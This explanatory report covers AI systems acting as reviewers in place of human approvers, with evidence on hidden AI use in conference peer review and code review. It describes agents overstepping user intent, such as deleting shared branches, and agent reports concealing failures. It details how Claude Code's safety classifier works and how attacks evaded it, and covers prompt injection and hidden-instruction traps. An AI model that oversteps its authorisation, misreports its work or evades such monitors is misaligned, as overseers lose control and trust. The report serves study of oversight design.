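# Human review of AI decisions when the reviewer is itself an AI agent

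## What does it mean for an AI agent to do the human review?

Human review of automated decisions requires a person to approve, correct or reject a computer system's decision before it takes effect. Engineers and lawyers usually call this keeping a "human in the loop". Organisations from hospitals to software companies rely on it when they let software make decisions about people or act on important systems, and they often offer it as the answer to concerns that the software may be wrong. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers of language models, both released products in which a second AI gives the approval that a user used to give. Employees can also pass their review work to a language model on their own, in which case the records may still show a human name.

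### Agents and approval steps

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or a database. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists three components of an agent, which are the model, the tools, and the instructions for how the agent should behave. The guide excludes simple chatbots and sentiment classifiers because their language models do not control how the work proceeds. This matters for review because an agent can act on its mistakes. If an agent with access to the payment system misreads a refund policy, it wrongly pays or withholds a refund, while a chatbot would only give a wrong answer.

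An approval step is the point in a workflow where an action waits for a reviewer to approve or reject it. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Guardrails and human review* describes how this works in the company's toolkit. A developer marks a tool, such as one that cancels customers' orders, as needing approval. When the model decides to use that tool, the run stops, and the software records a pending request instead of executing the action. The surrounding application then approves or rejects the request, and the run resumes from its saved state, possibly much later. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes the same cycle, but there the software also shows the reviewer the context of the action and keeps a record of the decision.

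This mechanism doesn't require a person. OpenAI defines human review as a pause in which "a person or policy" can approve or reject a sensitive action, and its sample code approves every pending request without asking anybody. The code is a programming example, not business advice, but it shows that the software checks only whether an approval exists. *Guarded Commits* (2026) adds that many companies handle approvals in a separate system, so the software that runs the workflow cannot enforce a completed approval on every path to the action. An agent with the right credential could then skip the approval by calling the final function directly.

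### Why organisations put a person there

The reasons for keeping a human in the loop come from several fields. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace one to aviation, where the operator is there to prevent unintended harm, and another to the debate on autonomous weapons, where a human must authorise consequential acts. The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list more roles that a person may play, including correction, resilience, justification, dignity and accountability, as well as less flattering ones such as adding friction or serving as a "warm body".

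Most organisations use human review mainly to catch errors, to authorise acts with serious consequences, and to have someone who carries responsibility. An AI reviewer, meaning a language model or agent that approves or rejects decisions, could plausibly catch errors, since that is largely a matter of comparing a decision with the file. It could serve the other two purposes less easily, because authority to approve a payment comes with a position in the organisation, and nobody can dismiss a model or hold it to account in court. Replacing the human reviewer with an AI may therefore catch more errors but leave the approval without proper authority or anyone responsible for it.

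### The refused refund

OpenAI lists refund approval as a typical task for agents, but says authorising large refunds should trigger human oversight until confidence in the agent grows.

Suppose a customer asks an online shop to take back a coat. The shop accepts returns within 30 days of delivery, and its model refuses this one because 36 days have passed since the scheduled delivery date. But the customer attached a carrier's scan showing that the parcel arrived nine days late, so the request came on day 27 and the customer is entitled to a refund. The shop's policy says that an employee reviews each refusal. The employee has forty to review and uses their own agent to read the file. The agent answers "agree", and the refusal stands.

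At least four arrangements could lie behind that one word, and they differ in what the record shows and in who did the judging.

The shop may have bought a product that openly replaces the human approver. Such products are already widely used in software development. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) presents one for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex works freely inside a sandbox, a closed environment with limited access to files and networks, and must ask before it acts outside. A separate agent now answers those requests in place of the user. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, the sandbox and its limits stay the same and only the reviewer changes. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an equivalent called auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the model that checks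 each action as "a substitute for a human approver". In an October 2026 update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic extended the default to new sessions in most of its Claude apps on several subscription plans. If the shop used such a product, its log could name the AI reviewer, and anyone who read the log would know that no employee had looked at the coat. The log would be accurate, but the shop's promise to its customers that an employee reviews each refusal would still be false.

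In the second arrangement, the employee pastes the file into a chatbot, reads "agree" and clicks the button. The language model has judged the refusal and the employee has passed on its answer, but the log records the employee's name and the time. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business AWS, recommends keeping timestamps and reviewer identities as an auditable record of human oversight. The log would contain the same entry if the employee had spent ten minutes on the carrier's scan.

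An agent may also work under the employee's login. It opens the review queue in the employee's browser, goes through the forty files and clicks the buttons. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity, notes that systems often log an agent's action "indistinguishably from an action taken directly by the user". The white paper calls this impersonation and contrasts it with delegation, in which the agent proves that it acts for a named user but remains separately identifiable, so the log identifies both the person and the agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys such proposals. In one of them, the user approves a standardised description of an operation, and a custodian that holds the credentials executes only the operation that matches.

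Delegation would correct the record in the lunch-hour case, but it wouldn't help with the pasted file, where the click really is the employee's. It also wouldn't show that the agent did what the employee wanted. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that an agent's credentials can pass every cryptographic check while the agent departs from the intent of the person it represents. For example, if the employee told the agent to look out for late deliveries and the agent ignored the instruction, the login would still be valid.

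Finally, an AI may write the summary and a person may sign it. The employee reads two lines, "Request made 36 days after delivery. Refusal consistent with policy", and approves. The log correctly shows a human approval, but the employee judged only the summary, and the AI chose which facts went into it. If the summary omits the carrier's scan, the employee can't learn of it by reading those two lines more carefully. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' reports concealed failures or misrepresented what had driven the agents' actions, and they recommend that auditors compare such summaries with the raw logs. Approval records seldom help an investigator find out what the approver read. *Guarded Commits* notes that GitHub's branch protection, a widely used approval mechanism for code, ties an approval to the exact change under review but not to a frozen copy of the evidence.

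| Arrangement | What the record shows | Who judged the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| A product openly replaces the approver | Approval by an AI reviewer | The AI reviewer, under rules that people wrote |
| The employee quietly passes the task to a language model | Approval by the employee | The language model |
| An agent acts under the employee's login | Approval by the employee | The agent; the employee may never have seen the case |
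| An AI writes the summary and the employee signs | Approval by the employee | The AI selected the facts, and the employee judged the summary |

The last three records look the same as the record of a careful human review. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, describes human oversight as the "active involvement of at least one human operator". An agent that clicks through the queue alone doesn't meet that description. An employee who pastes or signs meets it only if their involvement counts as "active", and whether that involvement satisfies a legal duty is a separate question.

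### Nominal and effective review

Review is nominal when it leaves a record but has little chance of changing a wrong decision. It is effective when it finds a substantial share of the wrong decisions and can change them in time. How soon the review must happen depends on the action. A shop can reverse a refused refund a week later, but a deleted database may be impossible to recover.

*LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, draws a similar distinction between ceremonial review, which is formal sign-off, and substantive review, in which the reviewer actively questions the evidence and the reasoning. Ceremonial review tends to displace substantive review when reviewers have too much to do or when the output reads fluently enough. Review also tends to become ceremonial when reviewers lack the power to change the outcome. SiliconANGLE's *Why ‘human in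 the loop’ falls short* (2026), an opinion piece by the industry analyst Jason Bloomberg, describes workplaces where the people in the loop cannot fix anything. An employee in the shop who found the scan but had no authority to overrule the model would be in that position.

Who performs a review does not determine whether it is nominal or effective, because a person can approve forty files without reading them and an agent can find the scan. In a checklist, the EDPS (2026) makes the broader point that how well human oversight works depends largely on the way an organisation sets it up and carries it out. Crootof and colleagues conclude that policymakers should regulate the whole system of person and machine instead of carelessly placing a person in it.

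Telling effective review from nominal review requires two numbers. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of wrong or dangerous decisions that a reviewer lets through. The false-block rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of acceptable decisions that a reviewer stops. Both come from treating review as what *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, calls a signal detection task, in which the reviewer searches mostly unremarkable material for cues that something is wrong.

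Suppose two employees each review the same 1,000 refusals, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong. The first reads the files and overturns 40 of the wrong refusals, but also overturns 95 of the right ones by mistake. That is a miss rate of 20 per cent (10 out of 50) and a false-block rate of 10 per cent (95 out of 950). The second approves every refusal unread, with a miss rate of 100 per cent and a false-block rate of zero. The first employee gets 895 cases right (40 plus 855) and the second gets 950, so the second has the higher overall accuracy even though 50 customers lost money that was theirs. This happens whenever wrong decisions are rare, which is why a single accuracy figure is a poor measure of a reviewer.

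Approval rates are hardly better evidence. A flawless reviewer would approve 95 per cent of these 1,000 refusals, so a high approval rate is compatible with both perfect review and no review at all. Only a check against known errors can distinguish the two.

Lowering one of the two rates usually raises the other. A reviewer that stops every doubtful case will miss few bad decisions but block many good ones, and one that tries to keep the queue moving will do the opposite. The right balance depends on how much harm each mistake does. For the shop, a false block leads to an unnecessary refund, but the consequences are different for a hospital or a power grid.

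### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation even when it is wrong. In the shop, the employee sees "refused, outside the return period" before opening the file, and from then on needs a reason to decide otherwise. Mitchell and colleagues list this separately as anchoring, in which people agree more readily with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own. They also describe approval fatigue, in which users who face one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve, and they argue that long use of automation wears down the skills a reviewer needs. An employee whose system is right 95 times in 100 also learns that checking rarely changes the outcome. CNIL (2024), the French data protection authority, warns of the opposite error too, in which some decision-makers reject a system's suggestions on principle, and says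 that human intervention of either kind can leave the results worse than the system's own. Automation bias raises the miss rate, and blanket distrust raises the false-block rate. Adding a second AI does not remove automation bias if a person still signs, because an employee who reads a summary sees two automated recommendations that agree and has even less reason to open the file.

### Two claims about AI reviewers

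One claim is that an AI reviewer removes the safeguard that human review is meant to provide. Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni (2026) argue that if a model has the final say, poorly supported content may pass "simply because it appears persuasive to another model". In *Paper Pilot*, their system for drafting scientific manuscripts with language models, AI reviewers may therefore advise, but only the manuscript's owner may approve. Their main experiment did not test this argument, because it measured invented citations and did not compare approval by a model with approval by a person.

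The other claim is that an AI reviewer works better than a tired person who clicks "approve". Anthropic reports that auto mode "matched or outperformed manual review" on every measure it tested. Users approve 97 per cent of the requests in Claude Code, and Anthropic suspects that many do so by reflex. Trębacz and colleagues also observe that users who are tired or lack expertise approve commands whose consequences they do not fully understand. Both companies sell the products in question, and Anthropic's comparison is with an average user clicking through prompts. Anthropic calls switching to auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who examines every action carefully, and it still advises customers to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

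Much of the disagreement is about which kind of human reviewer the AI would replace. Critics picture a careful employee who would have found the carrier's scan, while suppliers picture one who approves forty refusals in a morning with little scrutiny. An organisation can investigate which kind it employs and measure what share of the wrong refusals an agent would catch in the same forty files. It would still need to decide who is accountable to the customer when the agent makes the wrong decision about the coat.

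## How often do people hand their review to an AI?

Approval logs don't record when employees pass their review to a language model without saying so, so researchers have to infer how often it happens from other evidence, such as the wording of written reviews or usage data from coding tools. Scientific peer review is the best-measured case. At one large conference, a commercial detector classed about a fifth of the reviews as entirely AI-generated. There is also good data on how much software review has moved to AI, but much of it moved under open company policy, not through undisclosed use by employees.

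### Peer review at ICLR 2026

In peer review, researchers read an unpublished paper by others in their field, write an assessment and score it, and the conference or journal organisers then decide whether to accept it. Reviewers usually judge a person's work rather than an AI's decision, but their position is close to that of the shop employee with forty refusals, because the organisers rely on a particular person having read the material and can't see whether they did. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, publishes its reviews even for rejected papers, so outsiders can study them.

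Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, ran its detector on the reviews for ICLR 2026. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reported that 15,899 reviews, or 21 per cent, were fully AI-generated. Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*, which relays a news report in *Nature*, gives the total as 75,800 reviews. According to *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026), the detector classed the rest as entirely human (43 per cent), lightly edited by AI (22 per cent), moderately edited (9 per cent) or heavily edited (4 per cent). The total for all AI use is over half, but this would overstate how many people delegated the review itself, because a lightly edited review may contain only the reviewer's own judgement.

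To measure the detector's errors, Pangram also ran it on the reviews for ICLR 2022, which predate ChatGPT. It mistook about 1 in 1,000 of them for lightly AI-edited text, 1 in 10,000 for heavily AI-edited text and none for fully AI-generated text. These are Pangram's own figures, and *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) notes that the ICLR analysis has not been peer reviewed. However, the organisers of NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, cite internal and external audits that put Pangram's false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent.

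It is therefore unlikely that many of the 15,899 reviews were free of AI. Reviews that a person wrote and a language model then polished are harder for any detector to classify, and the 2022 reviews include none. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) assembled 50,156 reviews with known degrees of AI involvement to examine this problem. According to the summary in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), five detectors often classed polished human reviews as AI-written. Pangram designed its five classes to separate such cases, but some of the 21 per cent may still come from reviewers who judged the paper themselves and let a model rewrite their text.

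The 21 per cent also does not measure secret use, because ICLR allowed reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the output, and Emi does not report how many had disclosed it. The organisers later ran two detectors on all reviews and told area chairs, the senior researchers who weigh each paper's reviews, which reviews both detectors had flagged as entirely generated. The chairs were to treat a flag as one sign of low quality, much like a very short review.

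### Hidden instructions at ICML 2026

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) looked only for reviewers who had agreed not to use a language model and used one anyway. Its Policy A banned reviewers from using language models, while Policy B let them use the models to understand a paper and polish their text. ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* explains that reviewers stated which policy they preferred and authors could insist on Policy A. No reviewer who strongly preferred Policy B was assigned to Policy A.

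*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers caught violations. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each submitted paper. They then added an instruction to the paper's PDF, invisible to human readers, for any language model to include both phrases in its review. Reviewers who uploaded the PDF to a chatbot and copied its answer would then submit a review containing both phrases. The chance of drawing any given pair is below one in ten billion, so a person would be very unlikely to write the right pair by accident. The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging at least one review under Policy A at 0.0001. A person also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had only remarked on the hidden text.

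The method caught 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, and ICML deleted those reviews. ICML also rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of these reviewers, who were reviewing in return for having the papers considered. Fifty-one reviewers had used a language model in more than half of their reviews, and ICML removed them from the reviewer pool.

The 795 reviews are about 1 per cent of all reviews at the conference. The share among people who had promised to abstain must be higher, because the conference total includes reviews under Policy B, where ICML took no action. Many violations also went undetected. In tests before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80 per cent of the time, but not always, and a reviewer who reworded the answer would have escaped detection. The trick was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. Agarwal and colleagues concede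 they may have caught only "the most egregious and careless uses". ICML's 1 per cent is thus a minimum, with almost no false accusations. It doesn't contradict Pangram's 21 per cent, which covers every reviewer at a conference with looser rules.

Researchers disagree about whether conference organisers should use hidden prompts to catch AI peer reviews. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, a critic named Atito calls them a "poor mechanism" and says reviewers get too much of the blame because they are the visible point of failure. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, says the method is workable and that researchers overwhelmingly supported it.

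### Earlier estimates

Reviewers took up language models soon after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, estimated how much of the text in a whole set of reviews came from a model, without trying to classify any single review. They took older reviews as examples of human writing and had a language model write reviews as examples of AI writing. From these they estimated P(x), the probability of a sentence x if a person wrote it, and Q(x), its probability if a model did. Both depend only on which adjectives the sentence contains. ("Meticulous", for example, became almost 35 times as likely to occur in a sentence of an ICLR review.) If a share α of the new sentences comes from a model, the probability of each sentence is

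(1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x),

and the estimate is the α that makes the observed sentences most probable taken together.

On test mixtures with a known share of AI text, the estimate was off by less than 2.4 percentage points. For real reviews, it ranged from 6.5 per cent of the text at CoRL 2023, a robotics conference, to 16.9 per cent at EMNLP 2023, a language processing conference. The estimate for ICLR 2024 was 10.6 per cent. Reviews for fifteen *Nature* group journals showed no significant rise.

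Liang and colleagues could not tell whether a model had written a review or expanded a reviewer's bullet points, and they do not claim that many reviewers had whole reviews written for them. But the share of text written or expanded by a model was higher in reviews submitted in the last three days before a deadline, in reviews whose writers reported low confidence, and among reviewers who later replied less to the authors. These are only correlations, but they are what one would expect if reviewers used models to save time.

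Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Review Lottery*, used GPTZero, a commercial detector, to study reviews from the same conference, ICLR 2024. They counted a review as AI-assisted if GPTZero gave it less than a 50 per cent probability of human authorship. The detector also flagged about 1.7 per cent of reviews from before ChatGPT, so they subtracted that rate and estimated that 15.8 per cent of the 28,028 reviews were AI-assisted. They did not correct for AI-assisted reviews that GPTZero missed, so they treat the figure as a lower bound.

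| Source | What it counts | Share | Method | Known error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Text substantially modified by AI, four conferences in 2023–24 | 6.5–16.9% | Frequency of adjectives across all reviews | Under 2.4 points in tests |
| Russo Latona and colleagues | Reviews with AI assistance, ICLR 2024 | At least 15.8% | GPTZero | 1.7% of older reviews flagged; misses not estimated |
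| Emi | Fully AI-generated reviews, ICLR 2026 | 21% | Pangram's detector | No older review classed as fully generated; polished reviews uncertain |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Reviews that broke a ban, ICML 2026 | About 1% of all reviews | Hidden instructions in the papers | Almost no false positives; many misses |

The rise at ICLR from 15.8 per cent in 2024 to 21 per cent in 2026 probably understates the growth, because only the 2024 figure includes reviews written with partial AI help. The size of the increase is uncertain because the two figures come from different detectors.

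### What delegation did to scores and acceptances

Russo Latona and colleagues also asked whether AI-assisted reviews changed what happened to papers. They first compared reviews of the same paper, so differences between papers could not explain the result. The AI-assisted reviews gave scores that were on average 0.14 points higher on a ten-point scale. When an AI-assisted review and a human review gave different scores, the AI-assisted score was higher in 53.4 per cent of cases.

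An average shift this small could still matter near the acceptance threshold. To test that, the study matched each paper that had exactly one AI-assisted review to a similar paper with only human reviews. Both papers had the same number of reviews, and all but one of their scores were identical. For example, a paper with human scores of 5 and 6 and an AI-assisted score of 8 might be paired with one that had human scores of 5, 6 and 7. Papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. Among borderline papers, whose shared scores averaged between 5 and 6, their acceptance rate was 4.9 points higher than the 73.6 per cent for papers with only human reviews.

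This is reasonable evidence that AI-assisted reviews were more lenient, but weaker evidence that AI caused the leniency. Reviewers chose whether to use a model, and those who did may already have been more generous or more hurried. Emi also found higher scores in reviews with more AI involvement, and infers that reviewers let AI judge the papers as well as write the prose, since polishing alone shouldn't change the score. The same objection applies to that inference. Neither analysis established which papers deserved acceptance, so we can't calculate a miss rate from either.

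A randomised trial at ICLR 2025 instead used AI to suggest improvements to reviews after reviewers had submitted them, and the results were better. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which used five language-model steps to draft, merge, criticise and format the suggestions, and automated tests to block poor ones. It suggested ways to make vague criticisms specific, identified passages that already answered reviewers' questions, and flagged unprofessional remarks. It had no access to reviewers' scores and did not propose a verdict, and they could ignore its suggestions.

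Reviewers updated 26.6 per cent of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4 per cent in the control group. Two researchers preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 cases without knowing which version was which, but Thakkar and colleagues drew these cases from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions. Acceptance rates were 32.3 per cent with feedback and 30.8 per cent without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

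The reviewers in this trial had read the paper and committed to a score before the AI contributed anything, so they had no automated verdict to rely on. The main improvement was in the clarity of the reviews. The system rarely corrected a reviewer's misunderstanding of a paper, because its designers allowed this only when it could identify the error with certainty and quote the relevant passage. The trial therefore supports using AI to improve a review that a person has already done, but doesn't show whether the reviewers caught more bad papers.

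### Who reviews the code that agents write?

In software development, the approval step is code review. A developer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a colleague reads and approves it before it becomes part of the product. Agents now write many pull requests, and other agents review them. Some of this review is declared, such as when a company installs a reviewing bot that posts under its own name. Cases where a developer hands a review to an agent without saying so are much harder to count, because the approval comes from the developer's account.

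*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects, with between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. It identified AI-written changes by the traces that AI tools leave, so it would count AI code without such traces as human-written. Its detection techniques matched nothing in the first quarter of 2024, which served as a control period. By the end of the study period, they matched 17 per cent of pull requests.

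About 80 per cent of pull requests without AI traces had a formal review by a person other than their author, and this hardly changed over the period. The share for AI pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it may come from a few very active people. Among what the study calls "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the share dropped below 30 per cent. Only about half of this group's pull requests had human review even before agents arrived, so agents can't account for all of this group's low share.

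*On Autopilot?* (2026) found still less review in open-source projects. No one else reviewed or commented on 79 per cent of the merged pull requests that a person and an AI had produced together. Contributors who owned little of the code got such changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. The 79 per cent figure measures missing review, so it does not show how often people handed their review to an AI.

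### One company's reviewers under load

The most detailed account of how review moves from people to AI is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

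Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Not all of that is due to AI. The main estimate by He and colleagues, which removes company-wide changes in each month, is a 1.46-fold increase. Reviewers had to handle all the extra pull requests, whatever the cause. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 changed lines.

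The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. He and colleagues don't report what share had only an AI review, but it must be between 16 per cent (84 minus 68) and 32 per cent (all those without a human review). These are shares of all pull requests, including those the company never merged.

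Human reviews also became less likely to include comments. The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39 to 21 per cent, while approvals without any comment stayed at about half. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but gave roughly twice as many silent approvals. Some of these reviewers may have read the code and found nothing to say, and others may have approved it without reading it or asked an agent, but the data don't show how many did each.

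The remaining human review did not get faster either. Among merged pull requests with written human comments, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge before the surge, about 114 hours at the peak and still about 73 hours in 2026. The company kept up by sending fewer changes to human review, and late in the period it began approving some changes automatically.

Volume has grown in peer review as well. ICLR had 11,603 submissions in 2025 and 19,490 for 2026, a rise of 68 per cent. In both fields, the work grew faster than organisers or managers could easily find people to review it, though this does not prove that overload causes delegation.

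### What flat revert rates can show

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly. Once the analysis allowed for how busy developers were, they were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository within a week of merging an AI-written change.

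The revert figures are fair evidence that the AI reviewers did not let through many changes that visibly broke the product, because the company would probably have had to undo more changes if they had. The figures are much weaker evidence that the AI reviewers were as good as the people they replaced. Someone has to notice a defect before reverting it, and with fewer people reading the code, fewer may notice. Developers may also fix a defect with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Security holes and code that is hard to maintain can take longer to surface than the study lasted. Counting reversed refusals in the shop would have the same weakness, because a customer who gives up is never counted.

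The revert share also falls if pull requests grow faster than reverts. In He and colleagues' estimates, AI use at the level of April 2026 raised pull requests per developer 1.8-fold and reverts 1.4-fold, so a smaller share of changes was reverted even though the total number of reverts rose.

Another possible explanation is that human review never prevented many of the errors that lead to reverts, so replacing it would add few. But code review also spreads knowledge of the code among colleagues, and reverts don't measure the loss of that benefit. He and colleagues say they cannot rule out harm to quality, and they regard the company, which put no limit on spending on AI tools, as an unusually favourable case.

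### Annotators, claims, lending and moderation

These percentages should not be applied to paid annotators (who label data for AI systems), insurance claims handlers, loan officers or content moderators. Even among scientists, Liang and colleagues found clear AI use at machine-learning conferences but none they could detect in the *Nature* journals. The detection methods are also hard to transfer, because a claims handler's decision may consist of a click and a short note in a confidential file, which leaves very little text to analyze. An employer could adapt ICML's method and hide an instruction in a few test files, or examine the usage logs of its AI tools as He and colleagues did, but those logs would not show use of a chatbot on an employee's own phone.

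## How does an AI approver work in today's coding tools?

Anthropic and OpenAI have published detailed descriptions of the AI reviewers in Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review. In both products, most actions never reach a reviewer because fixed rules or a sandbox already allow them. The AI reviewer checks whether each remaining action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it, and the user sees only a few of these actions. Neither product's reviewer checks whether the agent's code is correct.

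### How auto mode sorts actions

Claude Code originally asked its user before it ran a command or changed a file. Users who tired of the prompts could switch them off or confine the agent to a sandbox, which takes effort to configure and gets in the way when a task needs the network. Anthropic built auto mode as a middle option. The company had kept a log of incidents in which the agent went further than the user intended, for example by deleting branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction.

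Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. It may be overeager and take a step that helps with the task but that the user never allowed. It may misjudge what a command will affect. It may follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page (prompt injection). Or it may pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic said in March 2026 that it did not see this in practice. Anthropic tuned the reviewer for overeager behaviour and honest mistakes because it had examples of both from internal testing.

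Each action the agent proposes passes through up to three tiers. Claude Code immediately runs actions that match a rule the user wrote earlier or use a tool on a fixed list of harmless ones, such as reading and searching files. It also edits files inside the project folder without asking, because developers can review those edits later in the version history. Everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer, goes to a second language model, which Anthropic calls the classifier.

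Anthropic found that about half of active command-line users in June 2026 had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules covered any Python script, which in practice means almost any command. Auto mode suspends such broad rules while it is on, because they would let the commands that can do the most damage bypass the classifier. Narrow rules, such as permission to run one particular test, stay in force. Anthropic warns that a narrow rule can still allow a command with a destructive option. It offers a setting that sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier, but this makes each of them slower.

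### A quick filter and a slower second look

The classifier first answers only yes or no to whether the action should be blocked, without writing out any reasoning. Its instructions at this stage are to err on the side of blocking. If it answers no, the action runs. If it answers yes, the same model reads the same material again, but the final instruction is now to reason carefully before deciding.

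The approver has two stages because reasoning about every command would be slow and expensive, while the quick filter alone stops too many harmless ones. In Anthropic's test on its employees' traffic, the second stage cut the false-block rate from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent. The second stage looks only at actions the filter has stopped, so it can't catch dangerous ones that the filter let through. It also releases a few dangerous actions that the filter had stopped.

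The classifier is instructed to judge an action by its real effect, not its wording. If the agent writes a script to a file and then runs it, the classifier has to judge what the script does. It also treats a chain of commands as one action, so the agent can't hide a deletion behind a harmless command.

The classifier is also instructed to treat an action as authorised only if the user asked for it. Anthropic gives an example adapted from its incident log, in which a user tells the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent lists the branches on the shared server, selects those whose names match a pattern and issues a command to delete them. The classifier should block this, because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A request to delete those particular branches on the server would have authorised it. Judging consent is the hardest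 part of the task, and Anthropic says most of the misses it examined came from the classifier reading too much into something the user had said.

The default rules also protect human review elsewhere in development. According to Anthropic's documentation on permission modes, the classifier blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved, approving its own pull request, or starting another agent that runs with neither human approval nor a sandbox.

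### What the classifier reads

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands the agent has issued or proposed. Claude Code removes the agent's prose and tool results, such as the text of a web page, from the classifier's input.

Anthropic removes the agent's prose from the classifier's input so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. An agent about to delete something might write that the user had implicitly approved it earlier, and the classifier could treat that claim as fact. Anthropic also removes tool results because planted instructions usually enter through them. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to an outside address "for validation". The classifier receives only the attempt to send the passwords, not the file, and should refuse it whatever the reason.

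Anthropic also tried adding the agent's prose and the tool results to the classifier's input. The classifier then did worse on a test set of overeager actions, perhaps because the transcript was longer and the agent's framing influenced the decision. When the classifier received only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for, so Anthropic kept the user's messages in the input.

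The drawback is that the classifier often can't tell where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job called "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the agent may have looked it up or invented it. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for better protection against prompt injection.

Anthropic has since restored some context. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, found attacks that got past the classifier, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about the environment it protects. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code now checks whether there is any and includes the result in the classifier's input. The classifier also receives the project's standing instructions to the agent. In newer versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's servers can do the checking as part of the session's ordinary requests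 to the model. Anthropic's documentation describes removing tool results from the requests that Claude Code itself sends to the classifier.

A reviewer with these restrictions would be of little use for the refused refund. The carrier's scan is in the customer's file, so it would reach the shop's agent as a tool result, which the reviewer would never see. The reviewer could establish that the agent had permission to refuse refunds, but not that this refusal was wrong. Removing tool results makes sense when the reviewer is checking what the user allowed, because the evidence for that is in the user's messages, but a reviewer needs the file to check whether a decision is correct.

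The main agent does read tool results, so instructions planted in them can still mislead it. A separate probe scans the results first and adds a warning if something looks like an attempt to take over the agent. An attacker would have to get past the probe and then steer the agent into an action that the classifier rates as both safe and authorised.

### Handoffs between agents

An agent can start other agents, called subagents, and give each of them part of a task. A subagent's instructions come from the main agent but appear where the user's messages would, so everything the main agent asks for looks authorised to a reviewer that relies on those messages. Anthropic has the classifier check the task before the subagent starts, when it can still compare the task with the user's original request.

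While the subagent works, its actions go through the same tiers and rules as the main agent's. When it finishes, the classifier reviews its full history, since a subagent that began with a harmless task may have read planted instructions while working. This final check can't stop anything, so if it finds a problem, the main agent still receives the subagent's report, with a security warning at the top. According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier now also reviews messages between agents before Claude Code delivers them.

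### What happens after a refusal

A refusal doesn't normally interrupt the user. The agent learns that the classifier has blocked the action and gets a reason, which in most sessions is now just the name of the rule. It then has to look for a safer way to continue without working around the block. Anthropic says this makes false blocks tolerable, because each one usually leads to a single retry instead of ending the session.

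After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the user approves the blocked action, auto mode resumes. Users can't change these limits. They are meant to stop an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want, although Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the organisation's systems.

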